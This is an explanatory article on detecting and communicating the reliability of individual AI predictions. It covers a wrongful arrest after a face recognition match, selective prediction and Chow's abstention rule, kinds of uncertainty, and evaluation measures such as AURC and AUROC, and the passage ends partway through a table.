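# Knowing when not to trust an AI prediction: detecting and communicating the reliability of individual outputs

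## What it means to trust a single prediction

Machine learning models return an output for nearly every input, including inputs they are likely to get wrong. Researchers who study the reliability of individual predictions ask how far someone can trust the output for one input, and what a system should do when that output is not good enough to use. They score outputs, withhold the low-scoring ones, flag unfamiliar inputs and look for ways to tell users how much doubt remains. They study both classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of classes, and language models, which write free text.

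A lawsuit filed in June 2026 concerns a single output. In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police obtained grainy surveillance footage of him, and a search in FACES, a face recognition system that Florida police forces share, returned a list of possible matches that included Robert Dillon. The police report put the software's confidence at 93 percent, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, and in August 2024 deputies arrested him at home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon had never been to Jacksonville Beach, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which gives the plaintiff's side. The state attorney's office cleared him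 after he sent it text messages indicating an ordinary day at work, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

A face recognition system converts the photograph of the unknown person into a numerical template, compares it with stored templates and gives each comparison a similarity score. The score measures how close two templates are, not the probability that both photographs show the same person, so a score of 93% does not mean Dillon is 93% likely to be the suspect.

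A high average accuracy would not have shown that a particular match was reliable either. Suppose the algorithm wrongly matches only one pair of photographs in a million. FACES held over 38.5 million images as of 2022, so a single search would turn up about 38 false matches. Most of the names on the list would be wrong even though the algorithm was right in 99.9999% of its comparisons, and all of them would be wrong if the offender's photograph was not in the database.

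Averages also pool easy inputs with hard ones. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and 60% of difficult ones has an overall accuracy of 97% if only one input in twenty is difficult. Someone with a difficult input learns little from the 97%. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, warn that when the training data contain few members of some group, accuracy for that group can be very poor while overall accuracy stays high. In the Florida case, the relevant group would have been grainy surveillance images, which differ a good deal from the well-lit mugshots and driving licence photographs in the database.

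### Terms and notation

In this section, x is an input, y is the correct answer and h is the predictor, so h(x) is the model's output. The *reliability* of h(x), also called pointwise reliability, is how far someone can trust the output for that particular x to be correct. An ideal check would compare h(x) with the true relationship between inputs and answers, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) denotes h\*. This check isn't available in practice because h\* is unknown, which is also why a predictor is needed.

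Systems therefore use a substitute, the *confidence score* c(x), a number that serves to rank outputs from most to least likely to be correct. For a neural network classifier the usual choice is the largest of the values that its final layer assigns to the classes. The designer then sets a *threshold* τ, and a selection function g determines whether the system answers:

g(x) = 1 if c(x) ≥ τ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

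When g(x) = 1 the user receives h(x). When g(x) = 0 the system abstains. *Abstention* can mean returning nothing, returning "I don't know", or passing the case to a person or another system, which is *deferral*. The whole arrangement, the pair (h, g), is *selective prediction*, or selective classification where the outputs are classes. (Many papers write f for the predictor and keep g.)

Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, φ = E[g(X)], where E is the average over the inputs it meets. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the answered inputs:

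R = E[ℓ(h(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ,

where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers selective risk with it.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network was 93.54% accurate when it classified every image. They set thresholds on one half of the held-out images and tested them on the other half, about 5,000 images.

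| Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% |
| 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 78.6% | 0.9% |

The system achieves the low error rate in the last row by withholding many correct answers along with the wrong ones. At 78.6% coverage, it abstains on roughly 1,070 of the 5,000 images. The full network makes about 320 errors on all 5,000, and the selective one makes about 36 on the images it answers, so the withheld outputs include about 285 errors and nearly 800 correct answers. About three in four abstentions were unnecessary, in the sense that the network had the right class.

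A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. It has good *ranking* if it scores right answers above wrong ones. If a model with 70% accuracy attaches "70%" to every answer, its score is calibrated but useless for abstention, because no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, halving every value of a calibrated score with a perfect ranking destroys the calibration, but a threshold half as high still selects the same answers. Only the order matters for setting a threshold, which is why Geifman and El-Yaniv could use the network's raw class values even though other researchers had criticised them as poor probabilities. Calibration matters once a person reads the number and acts on it, as the Florida police did.

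Developers need to choose τ using data that the model has not trained on, because a model's confidence on its training examples can be misleadingly high. A *calibration set* consists of labelled examples that developers keep out of training so they can use them to set a threshold or adjust the scores.

All of these measurements assume that future inputs resemble those in the calibration set. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, such as a photograph of a dog among chest X-rays, comes from a different process than the training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training or calibration data and the data it receives in use, and it can occur even when no single input looks odd. Saria and Subbaswamy cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from chest X-rays at the hospital where developers trained it but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Dietterich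 (2025) points out in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that the statistical guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs from the training distribution. If real use concentrates on a region that the training data barely cover, the error can be arbitrarily large.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. *Ambiguity rejection* applies when the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and answer, typically because the input fits several answers. *Novelty rejection* applies when the input is too different from anything in the training data.

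Ambiguity in a prediction can come from the world or from the model, and more training data of the same kind fixes neither. Two patients with identical test results can have different diseases, and no model that sees only those results can tell them apart. Doing so would require another test. The model itself is the source when, for example, the true boundary between two classes is curved but the designer has chosen a method that draws only straight lines. The model will then be wrong about cases that fall between the line and the curve.

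An input can be novel for several reasons. No training set contains every situation, sensors break, attackers construct inputs to mislead the model, and the world changes so that new kinds of case appear. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, give the medical example of a filter that withholds predictions for patients younger than any in the training data. More data does help with novelty, provided it covers the kinds of case the training set lacked.

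A system needs to test for both ambiguity and novelty, because a test for one can miss the other entirely. A common test for ambiguity is distance from the decision boundary, the line at which the classifier switches from one class to another. An input unlike anything in training may lie very far from that line, in which case the test will rate the prediction as highly reliable. A stand-alone filter, which uses only the input x, can measure how unusual that input is, but not whether the model scored two classes almost equally. Detecting ambiguity requires a selection function with access to the predictor. Hendrickx and colleagues note that designers typically use stand-alone filters only for novelty.

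A blurred surveillance image can raise both problems at once, because its few pixels fit many faces and the image differs from the photographs in the database.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature describes the same problem in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted and is usually considered irreducible. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model reduces it. Ruggieri and Pugnana associate ambiguity rejection with aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection with epistemic uncertainty.

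This works as a first approximation, but it already fails for the straight-line classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues count that classifier's mistakes as ambiguity, while Ruggieri and Pugnana place the choice of model structure under epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) report in *Position* that researchers disagree on this point. Some treat the error that remains in the best model *of the chosen type* as aleatoric, since no amount of data removes it, while others object that one could choose another type.

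The definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict as well, and Kirchhof and colleagues show it with a very small example. A model has to predict a yes-or-no outcome. After training, only two hypotheses survive, and they are equally plausible: the outcome is always yes, or it is always no. One widely used formula splits total uncertainty as follows:

total entropy = average entropy under each hypothesis + mutual information between hypothesis and outcome.

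Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. When the two hypotheses are mixed, yes and no are equally likely, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each hypothesis alone predicts one outcome with certainty, so the average entropy, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, is 0. The remaining 1 bit is epistemic uncertainty, the highest value possible. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses remain. By that measure it is close to the minimum here, because training has ruled out all but two. A third group measures it by distance from the training data, so they would need to know where the data lie to give an answer.

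Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which many methods' estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so having both estimates gave hardly more information than having one.

Later work weakens this finding but does not overturn it. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the answers artificially, so that they knew the true amount of each kind of uncertainty. The true amounts were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average under one common definition of epistemic uncertainty, so some of the overlap is real. Under that definition, most of the 17 methods tested added little correlation beyond this. They added more under the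 definition the researchers prefer, which also counts the model's own systematic error. The tests covered only models that predict numbers from tables, so they do not show how image classifiers or language models would perform.

Their results also show that a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee good novelty detection. They trained models on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimates picked out red ones. The methods with the best epistemic estimates did well when the red wines were far from the training data. When the researchers matched red and white wines for distance from that data, those same methods barely distinguished them.

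Other critics object to the framework itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the inconsistent usage to a two-way split that is too simple for machine learning. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects reducibility as the way to distinguish the two kinds and describes epistemic uncertainty that is irreducible but still affects the predictions. The distinction also shifts in conversation, where uncertainty from an unclear question looks irreducible until the chatbot asks the user what they meant.

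Someone deciding whether to use an output can leave much of this unsettled, because the decision depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, whatever the cause is called. The cause matters for the next step, where it is easier to determine whether another measurement or more training data would help than which of two disputed quantities is large.

### From character recognition to reliability engineering

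The idea of letting a machine reject an input rather than classify it comes from work on the automatic reading of print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to recognising worn or badly printed characters. The designer assigns weights to the consequences of the system's decisions, and the best system has the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered a version without weights, which minimises errors for a given rate of rejection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rejection rule and derived the general relation between errors and rejections under it.

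Chow assumed that the designer knows the probabilities involved. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what is possible when the designer has only a finite set of training examples. They gave selective classification its current terms, risk and coverage. They also studied an extreme case they called perfect learning, in which the system must never be wrong when it answers.

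A system can guarantee zero errors by keeping every hypothesis that agrees with all the training examples and answering only where those hypotheses all give the same answer. If the true hypothesis is in the original set, it is always kept, so a unanimous answer must be correct. With a finite number of hypotheses, the share of inputs on which the system abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, and no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. With infinitely many hypotheses, the guarantee can become worthless. Even for straight-line classifiers, there are distributions of inputs on which a system that must never err has to abstain on everything. The guarantee also requires noise-free data in which the input determines the correct answer, which rules out cases where patients with identical test results have different outcomes.

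In a tutorial at a conference on fairness and accountability, Saria and Subbaswamy placed abstention in a wider context. They complained that machine learning, unlike bridge and nuclear engineering, had no framework for reasoning about failures, and they borrowed three principles from reliability engineering.

- *Failure prevention* comes before release. It means looking for likely sources of error in advance: inadequate data, differences between the training environment and the place of use, wrong modelling assumptions, and poor documentation that leads people to use a model for something it was not built to do.
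- *Failure identification and reliability monitoring* takes place in use. For each new input the system assesses its own output and rejects it if it appears unreliable, for instance because there are few training examples nearby or because the model did badly on those there are.
- *Maintenance* is the repair of failures once they occur, including the decision on when to update a model and how to do so without breaking what already worked. Saria and Subbaswamy called it a largely open area.

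Selective prediction belongs to the second of these. It does nothing to make h better.

### Safety and robustness

"Safe" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in public debate about AI. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes research on safe machine learning as the effort to identify causes of unintended behaviour and make such behaviour less likely. Part of this is robustness, which means that a system keeps working within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. A robust image classifier, for example, is still right when the image is noisy or someone has tampered with it. Saria and Subbaswamy consider robustness too narrow a goal, partly because it doesn't address failures such as using a model for the wrong purpose.

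One property can exist without the other. A classifier that fails on every foggy photograph is not robust to fog, but if it reliably detects fog and hands those photographs to a person, the system around it may be safe to use. Similarly, with the CIFAR-10 network's threshold at its strictest setting, wrong answers reach the user on about 0.7% of all images, compared with 6.5% without it, even though the network still makes the same mistakes.

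The safety of such a system is limited by how well it detects errors, and it makes some errors with high confidence. Saria and Subbaswamy call these "unknown unknowns". Dietterich treats safety as continuous control by the people and organisations around a system. He recommends counting anomalies and near misses to reveal new kinds of failure before they do harm, but adds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

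When a model abstains, what happens next must also be safe. A character reader can safely set a smudged page aside. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that disengages and alerts its driver, which is safe only if the driver is awake.

People also have to act on signs that a prediction is unreliable. In a 2015 case that the ACLU of Florida recounts, the FACES algorithm gave a match a low confidence score, but an analyst still gave officers the man's name as the likely offender. The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that FACES results are strictly investigative leads. According to the complaint, the rule didn't explain how to judge the quality of an image or what further evidence officers must obtain. The line-up in Dillon's case looked like such evidence, but an algorithm that searches for the most similar face will find someone a witness is also likely to pick. ID Tech's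 *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit proceed, ruling that an uncorroborated conclusion by AI cannot justify an arrest. The complaint in that suit also cites a police policy that treats a match only as a lead.

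## Weighing the cost of an error against the cost of abstaining

The CIFAR-10 network in the previous section can label every image and get 6.5% of them wrong, or leave about a fifth of the images unlabelled and get 0.9% of the rest wrong. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a wrong label does and how much trouble an unlabelled image causes. Chow's rule uses these two quantities to set the threshold for withholding a label.

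### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has loss *e*, an abstention has loss *a*, and a right answer has no loss. Let *p* be the probability that the model's output for a given input is right.

If the system answers, it pays e with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)e. If it abstains, it pays a for certain. Answering costs no more than abstaining when

(1 − p)e ≤ a.

Dividing both sides by e gives 1 − p ≤ a/e, and rearranging gives

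p ≥ 1 − a/e.

If an error costs ten times as much as an abstention, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each input also minimizes the expected total cost, provided that one abstention does not raise the cost of the next.

Only the ratio a/e of the cost of abstaining to the cost of an error matters, so the designer can count in either dollars or minutes. If right answers also have a cost k, (a − k)/(e − k) replaces a/e, the ratio that Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*.

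The rule is useful only if, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, a right answer costs less than an abstention and an abstention costs less than an error. With two classes, an abstention must cost less than half as much as an error, because a model that picks the likelier class is right at least half the time, and so the expected cost of answering is never more than half the cost of an error. With ten classes, the likeliest one may have a probability of barely 0.1, so abstaining can have a lower expected cost than answering as long as an abstention costs less than 0.9 times as much as an error.

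Exams with negative marking apply the same rule in another form. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is at least zero when

p ≥ L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a candidate should always guess. This is Chow's rule with a/e = 1/(1 + L), because a blank scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + L points less.

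Researchers testing language models define the scheme in several ways. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the penalty L. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines the points in terms of the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a version from Kalai and colleagues that gives partial credit for abstaining.

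| Scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer when p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 0 | −a | −e | 1 − a/e |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −L | L/(1 + L) |
| Threshold in the points | 1 − τ | 0 | −τ | τ |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 | t |

A scoring scheme gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Wang and colleagues found that language models hardly changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100.

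### When one kind of error is worse

Chow's rule in its simplest form treats all errors alike. In medicine they rarely are. Suppose that missing a disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a specialist's review costs 4, and let q be the probability that the patient has the disease. The system has three options:

- Report "no disease", with an expected cost of 100q.
- Report "disease", with an expected cost of 10(1 − q).
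- Send the case to review, at a cost of 4.

Answering "no disease" has a lower expected cost than review when 100q < 4, or q < 0.04. Answering "disease" has a lower expected cost than review when 10(1 − q) < 4, or q > 0.6. Cases with q between 0.04 and 0.6 should go to the specialist.

The system clears a patient only if the probability of no disease is at least 96%, but it reports the disease if the probability of disease is at least 60%. A patient with a 10% probability of disease therefore goes to review, even though "no disease" would be right nine times in ten, while a patient with a 70% probability gets a diagnosis. A single threshold on the model's confidence in its output cannot produce this pattern, because it would never withhold a prediction made with 90% confidence while releasing one made with 70%.

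Without a specialist, the system would switch from "no disease" to "disease" at q = 1/11, or about 0.09, where both reports have an expected cost of about 9.1. Review is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than this. The cost of review should also include the specialist's mistakes. If the specialist misses one diseased patient in fifty, review costs 4 + 2q, and the upper threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

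Abstentions, like errors, can differ in how much harm they do. Sending a case for review wastes a healthy patient's time, but it may delay a sick patient's treatment. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives formulas for the two thresholds that account for differences among both errors and abstentions.

Doctors have had a similar rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the higher one, and test in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors may treat malaria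 even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

### Three ways to state the requirement

Not everyone who commissions a system can put a price on an error. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, named three ways to state what the system should achieve:

- The *cost-based* model sets a price for errors and abstentions and minimises the total.
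- The *bounded-improvement* model sets a maximum selective risk and answers as many inputs as possible within it.
- The *bounded-abstention* model sets a minimum coverage and makes the selective risk as low as possible.

The table below gives the total cost per 100 CIFAR-10 images at the five settings from the previous section, counting each abstention as 1 and each error as 2, 3 or 20.

| Coverage | Error costs 2 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 20 |
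|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | **13.0** | 19.5 | 130.0 |
| 96.0% | 13.4 | 18.1 | 98.1 |
| 89.7% | 15.0 | **17.3** | 56.9 |
| 84.7% | 17.8 | 19.1 | 40.7 |
| 78.6% | 22.8 | 23.5 | **35.5** |

When an error costs twice as much as an abstention, the network should label everything. When it costs three times as much, 89.7% coverage gives the lowest total cost. A designer who capped the error rate at 3% or the abstention rate at 12% would also choose 89.7% coverage.

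Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that this is true in general. If the true probabilities are known, the best solution under all three models has the same form. The classifier picks the output with the lowest expected loss, r(x), and the system answers when r(x) is below a threshold α and abstains when it is above. The three models differ only in how they set α. In the cost-based model, α is the cost of abstaining. In the other two, it depends on how many easy and hard inputs the system receives. The same kind of threshold rule is also best for a fixed classifier that is not optimal, which matters because developers usually add abstention to a model they already have.

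When r(x) exactly equals α, the system may have to choose at random whether to answer. Suppose half of all inputs carry a 2% risk of error and the other half 10%, and the error rate among answered inputs must not exceed 5%. Answering only the easy half gives an error rate of 2%, while answering everything gives 6%. The best solution is to answer all the easy inputs and a random 60% of the hard ones, which gives 80% coverage and a selective risk of exactly 5%. Random choice is never necessary in the cost-based model, because answering and abstaining have the same expected cost at a tie. With scores that vary continuously, exact ties are usually too rare to matter.

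The cap holds only on average, so the system still answers some inputs that carry a 10% risk, twice the limit.

A cap on the error rate also implies a weighting of errors against abstentions, even if no one has stated it. In this example, answering and abstaining are equally good at a 10% risk of error, so one error counts as much as ten abstentions. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) gives an explicit relation between the target error rate and the cost of abstaining. A team that has agreed on a cap can use this relation to check whether it would defend the implied weighting.

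The cost-based model suits work where both costs are in the same unit. If a misrouted parcel costs $6 to send again and reading its label by hand costs 20 cents, the threshold is 1 − 0.2/6, or about 0.97. Franc and colleagues point out that it is hard to assign a cost to abstentions when they are measured in different units from errors, as with hours of a radiologist's time and patients harmed.

A cap on the error rate works better when a contract or safety standard specifies how many errors are acceptable and people can handle whatever the system declines. A very strict cap may be impossible to meet at any threshold, and showing that a cap holds on future inputs requires a statistical guarantee. A cap on abstentions works better when reviewers' time is the main constraint. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes it as a model for cases where nobody can precisely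 quantify the harm of an abstention, but the speed at which people can process abstentions is the bottleneck. Hendrickx and colleagues cite a breast tumour detector whose designers set its thresholds this way to limit manual work. A cap on abstentions doesn't limit errors, so if cases become harder and the cap stays the same, more wrong answers get through.

### Disputed costs

Even experts in the same field act as if they weigh the harm of an error against the burden of abstaining very differently. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) gave 200 clinicians descriptions of patients, varied the probability of disease at random, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For influenza, American doctors began testing at a probability of 4.5% and Swiss doctors at 32%. If a test settled the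 diagnosis, the American threshold would imply that a missed case is about 22 times as bad as a test, and the Swiss threshold that it is about three times as bad. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, the Americans started treatment at 76% and the Swiss at 58%.

Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the two healthcare systems may explain this. If so, each group's threshold could be right for its own country but wrong for the other. Doctors' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what they value. *The threshold model revisited* notes that they often act above or below the threshold that expected costs would give.

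Disagreement about costs matters less if it leaves most decisions unchanged. In the disease example, suppose some doctors put the cost of a missed disease at 50 and others at 200. The lower threshold is then between 0.02 and 0.08, and the upper one stays at 0.6. The doctors agree on what to do with a patient at 0.01, 0.3 or 0.9, so they only need to settle what to do with patients between 0.02 and 0.08.

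A cap on abstentions can replace explicit costs, but the abstentions may fall disproportionately on one class. Guan and colleagues tested Pietraszek's bounded-abstention method on a dataset of shellfish measurements with 335 positive and 3,842 negative examples. With equal error costs and abstentions capped at 10% overall, it abstained on 30% of the positives and only 8% of the negatives. Their own method, which caps each class separately, abstained on 9% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. This avoids stating a cost, but someone still has to choose each cap, and that choice should reflect which error is worse.

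### Probabilities that are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate. Suppose an error costs 10 and an abstention costs 1, so the threshold for answering is 0.9. If an overconfident model assigns 0.95 to a group of answers of which only 80% are right, the system gives all of them, at an expected cost of 2 each, when abstaining would have cost 1. If an underconfident model assigns 0.85 to answers that are right 97% of the time, the system abstains at a cost of 1 each, when answering would have had an expected cost of 0.3.

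Hendrickx and colleagues therefore advise against applying Chow's formula directly to estimated probabilities. They prefer a method by Tortorella (2000), which derives the threshold from the costs and the classifier's true and false positive rates at different settings. A simpler version is to try many thresholds on a calibration set and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This only requires scores that rank the predictions well. Designers who cap errors or abstentions can set their thresholds the same way.

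One threshold for all inputs can still fail if the model is overconfident about only some of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. However, setting more thresholds requires more labelled data.

A threshold can also stop meeting its requirement when conditions change. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answer 300 questions about video clips, first from up to 18 frames of each clip and then from only 6. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that its confidence does not track how much evidence it has. However, at one threshold, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% with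 fewer frames, while the error rate stayed at about 9%. A team that had capped errors at 10% would have stayed within its limit, with more questions left unanswered, but a team that had capped abstentions at 40% would have exceeded its limit.

### When abstaining is dangerous

Chow's rule permits abstention only because an error is worse than abstaining. This may not be true for a self-driving car at motorway speed, because the car keeps moving while the system withholds its output.

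Suppose a wrong manoeuvre costs 100. If the car can slow down and stop safely at the roadside, abstaining might cost 5, including the chance that the stop goes wrong, and the confidence threshold for acting is 0.95. If the only fallback is a driver who may be asleep, abstaining might cost 60, and the threshold falls to 0.4. The system should then act even on some outputs that are more likely to be wrong than right, because handing over has a higher expected cost. If abstaining costs 100 or more, the system should never abstain.

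The cost of abstaining also changes from moment to moment. Stopping is fairly safe on an empty street but dangerous in a tunnel, so the right threshold differs. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that the literature typically assumes this cost is constant. Designers of such a system need to build the fallback before they tune the threshold. If the only fallback were the sleeping driver, a car that kept the threshold of 0.95 would give up control when its output was 90% likely to be right, replacing an expected cost of 10 with one of 60.

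## Measuring whether a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones

A threshold splits a list of outputs ranked by confidence in two, so it can only work as well as the ranking. If wrong answers rank near the top, any threshold high enough to withhold them will also withhold most of the right answers. Researchers measure the quality of a ranking in several ways, and which of two systems scores better can depend on the measure.

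The differences are easiest to see in a small example. A classifier makes ten predictions and gets eight right. Ranked from most to least confident, the errors are fourth and ninth. Each row of the table shows the result if the system answers that input and every input above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Place | Confidence | Result | Selective risk | Lowest possible selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all ten inputs |
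|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | **wrong** | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 0.200 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.79 | right | 0.167 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.77 | right | 0.143 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | right | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.73 | **wrong** | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.71 | right | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
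| Average | 0.85 | | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.09 |

### The risk–coverage curve

A *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. In the example, it stays at zero for the first three predictions and jumps to 25% with the first error. It then falls to 12.5% as more correct answers follow, and ends at 20%, the classifier's ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold does not always lower the risk, since this system has a higher error rate when it answers four inputs than when it answers eight.

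A team that knows what coverage it needs can read off the selective risk at that point. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this figure useful for a particular application, such as telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. Researchers who compare methods don't know what thresholds later users will choose, so they average the selective risk across all coverages. This average is called the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC). It is 0.131 in the example, and lower is better. Traub and colleagues describe AURC as the most common measure of its kind.

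AURC rewards both an accurate classifier and a good ranking, but it weights errors at the top of the list very heavily. An error in first place counts at every coverage, and at the lowest coverage it is the only answer the system gives. In a list of ten answers, it adds (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10 = 0.293 to the AURC, while an error in last place adds 0.01. In a test set of 10,000 images, an error in first place counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

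Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One was both more accurate and better at ranking, but the other scored better on AURC. The difference came from a few errors at the confident end of the list, four out of 446 for the better method, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes in the test set can therefore change which method looks best.

*Excess AURC* is the AURC minus that of the best possible ordering, which puts both errors at the bottom. That ordering has an AURC of 0.031, so the excess is 0.100. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed the measure in 2018 to isolate the quality of the ranking from the effect of accuracy, but some of that effect remains. If the confidence scores are random numbers and the test set is large, the excess AURC is −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy. Random scores therefore get 0.18 on a classifier that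 is 80% accurate and 0.05 on one that is 95% accurate, although they are equally useless on both.

### Generalised risk

Traub and colleagues trace the weakness of AURC to the denominator of selective risk, which is the number of answered inputs. Dividing errors by this number suits someone who has already received an answer. To judge a whole system, they propose *generalised risk*, which divides errors by the number of all inputs, answered or not. It is the probability that an input leads to a wrong answer reaching the user, shown in the last column of the table. Its average over all coverages is the *area under the generalised risk–coverage curve* (AUGRC), which is 0.09 in the example. An error in first place adds 0.10, and an error in each later place adds 0.01 less than the one before.

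AUGRC can mislead when an application needs a very low error rate. For example, a classifier that is 95% accurate but has random confidence scores gets an AUGRC of 0.025, while one that is 75% accurate but ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets 0.031. Lower is better, so the first classifier comes out ahead. Yet no threshold can bring its error rate below 5%, while the second can answer three quarters of its inputs without a mistake. The second classifier has the better AURC, 0.034 to 0.050. AURC weights confident errors heavily, which is a fault when labels are noisy but useful when only the safest cases will be answered. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the area if some coverages are irrelevant to the application.

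### AUROC

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The example contains 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Three right answers rank above the error in fourth place and seven rank above the error in ninth place, so the ranking orders 10 of the 16 pairs correctly and the AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625.

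AUROC measures ranking and ignores how many errors there are. Suppose a change to the classifier makes the tenth prediction wrong as well. Accuracy falls to 70%, but the new error is at the bottom of the list, where it is easy to detect. The ranking now orders 17 of 21 pairs correctly, so AUROC rises to 0.81, while AUGRC worsens from 0.09 to 0.10. Methods that alter training to produce better confidence scores also alter the classifier's errors, so comparing them by AUROC alone can make a method look better because it adds easily detected errors. Jaeger and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and Traub and colleagues follow them in judging the classifier and its confidence score together.

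For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, a formula connects the two measures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The last term is the value under a perfect ranking, and the rest comes from ranking mistakes. In the example, the formula gives 0.375 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.08. This differs slightly from 0.09 because the 0.09 is an average over ten separate points, while the formula is for a continuous curve. The difference disappears in large test sets.

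The next table compares the original example with three other lists of ten predictions.

| Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.131 | 0.09 |
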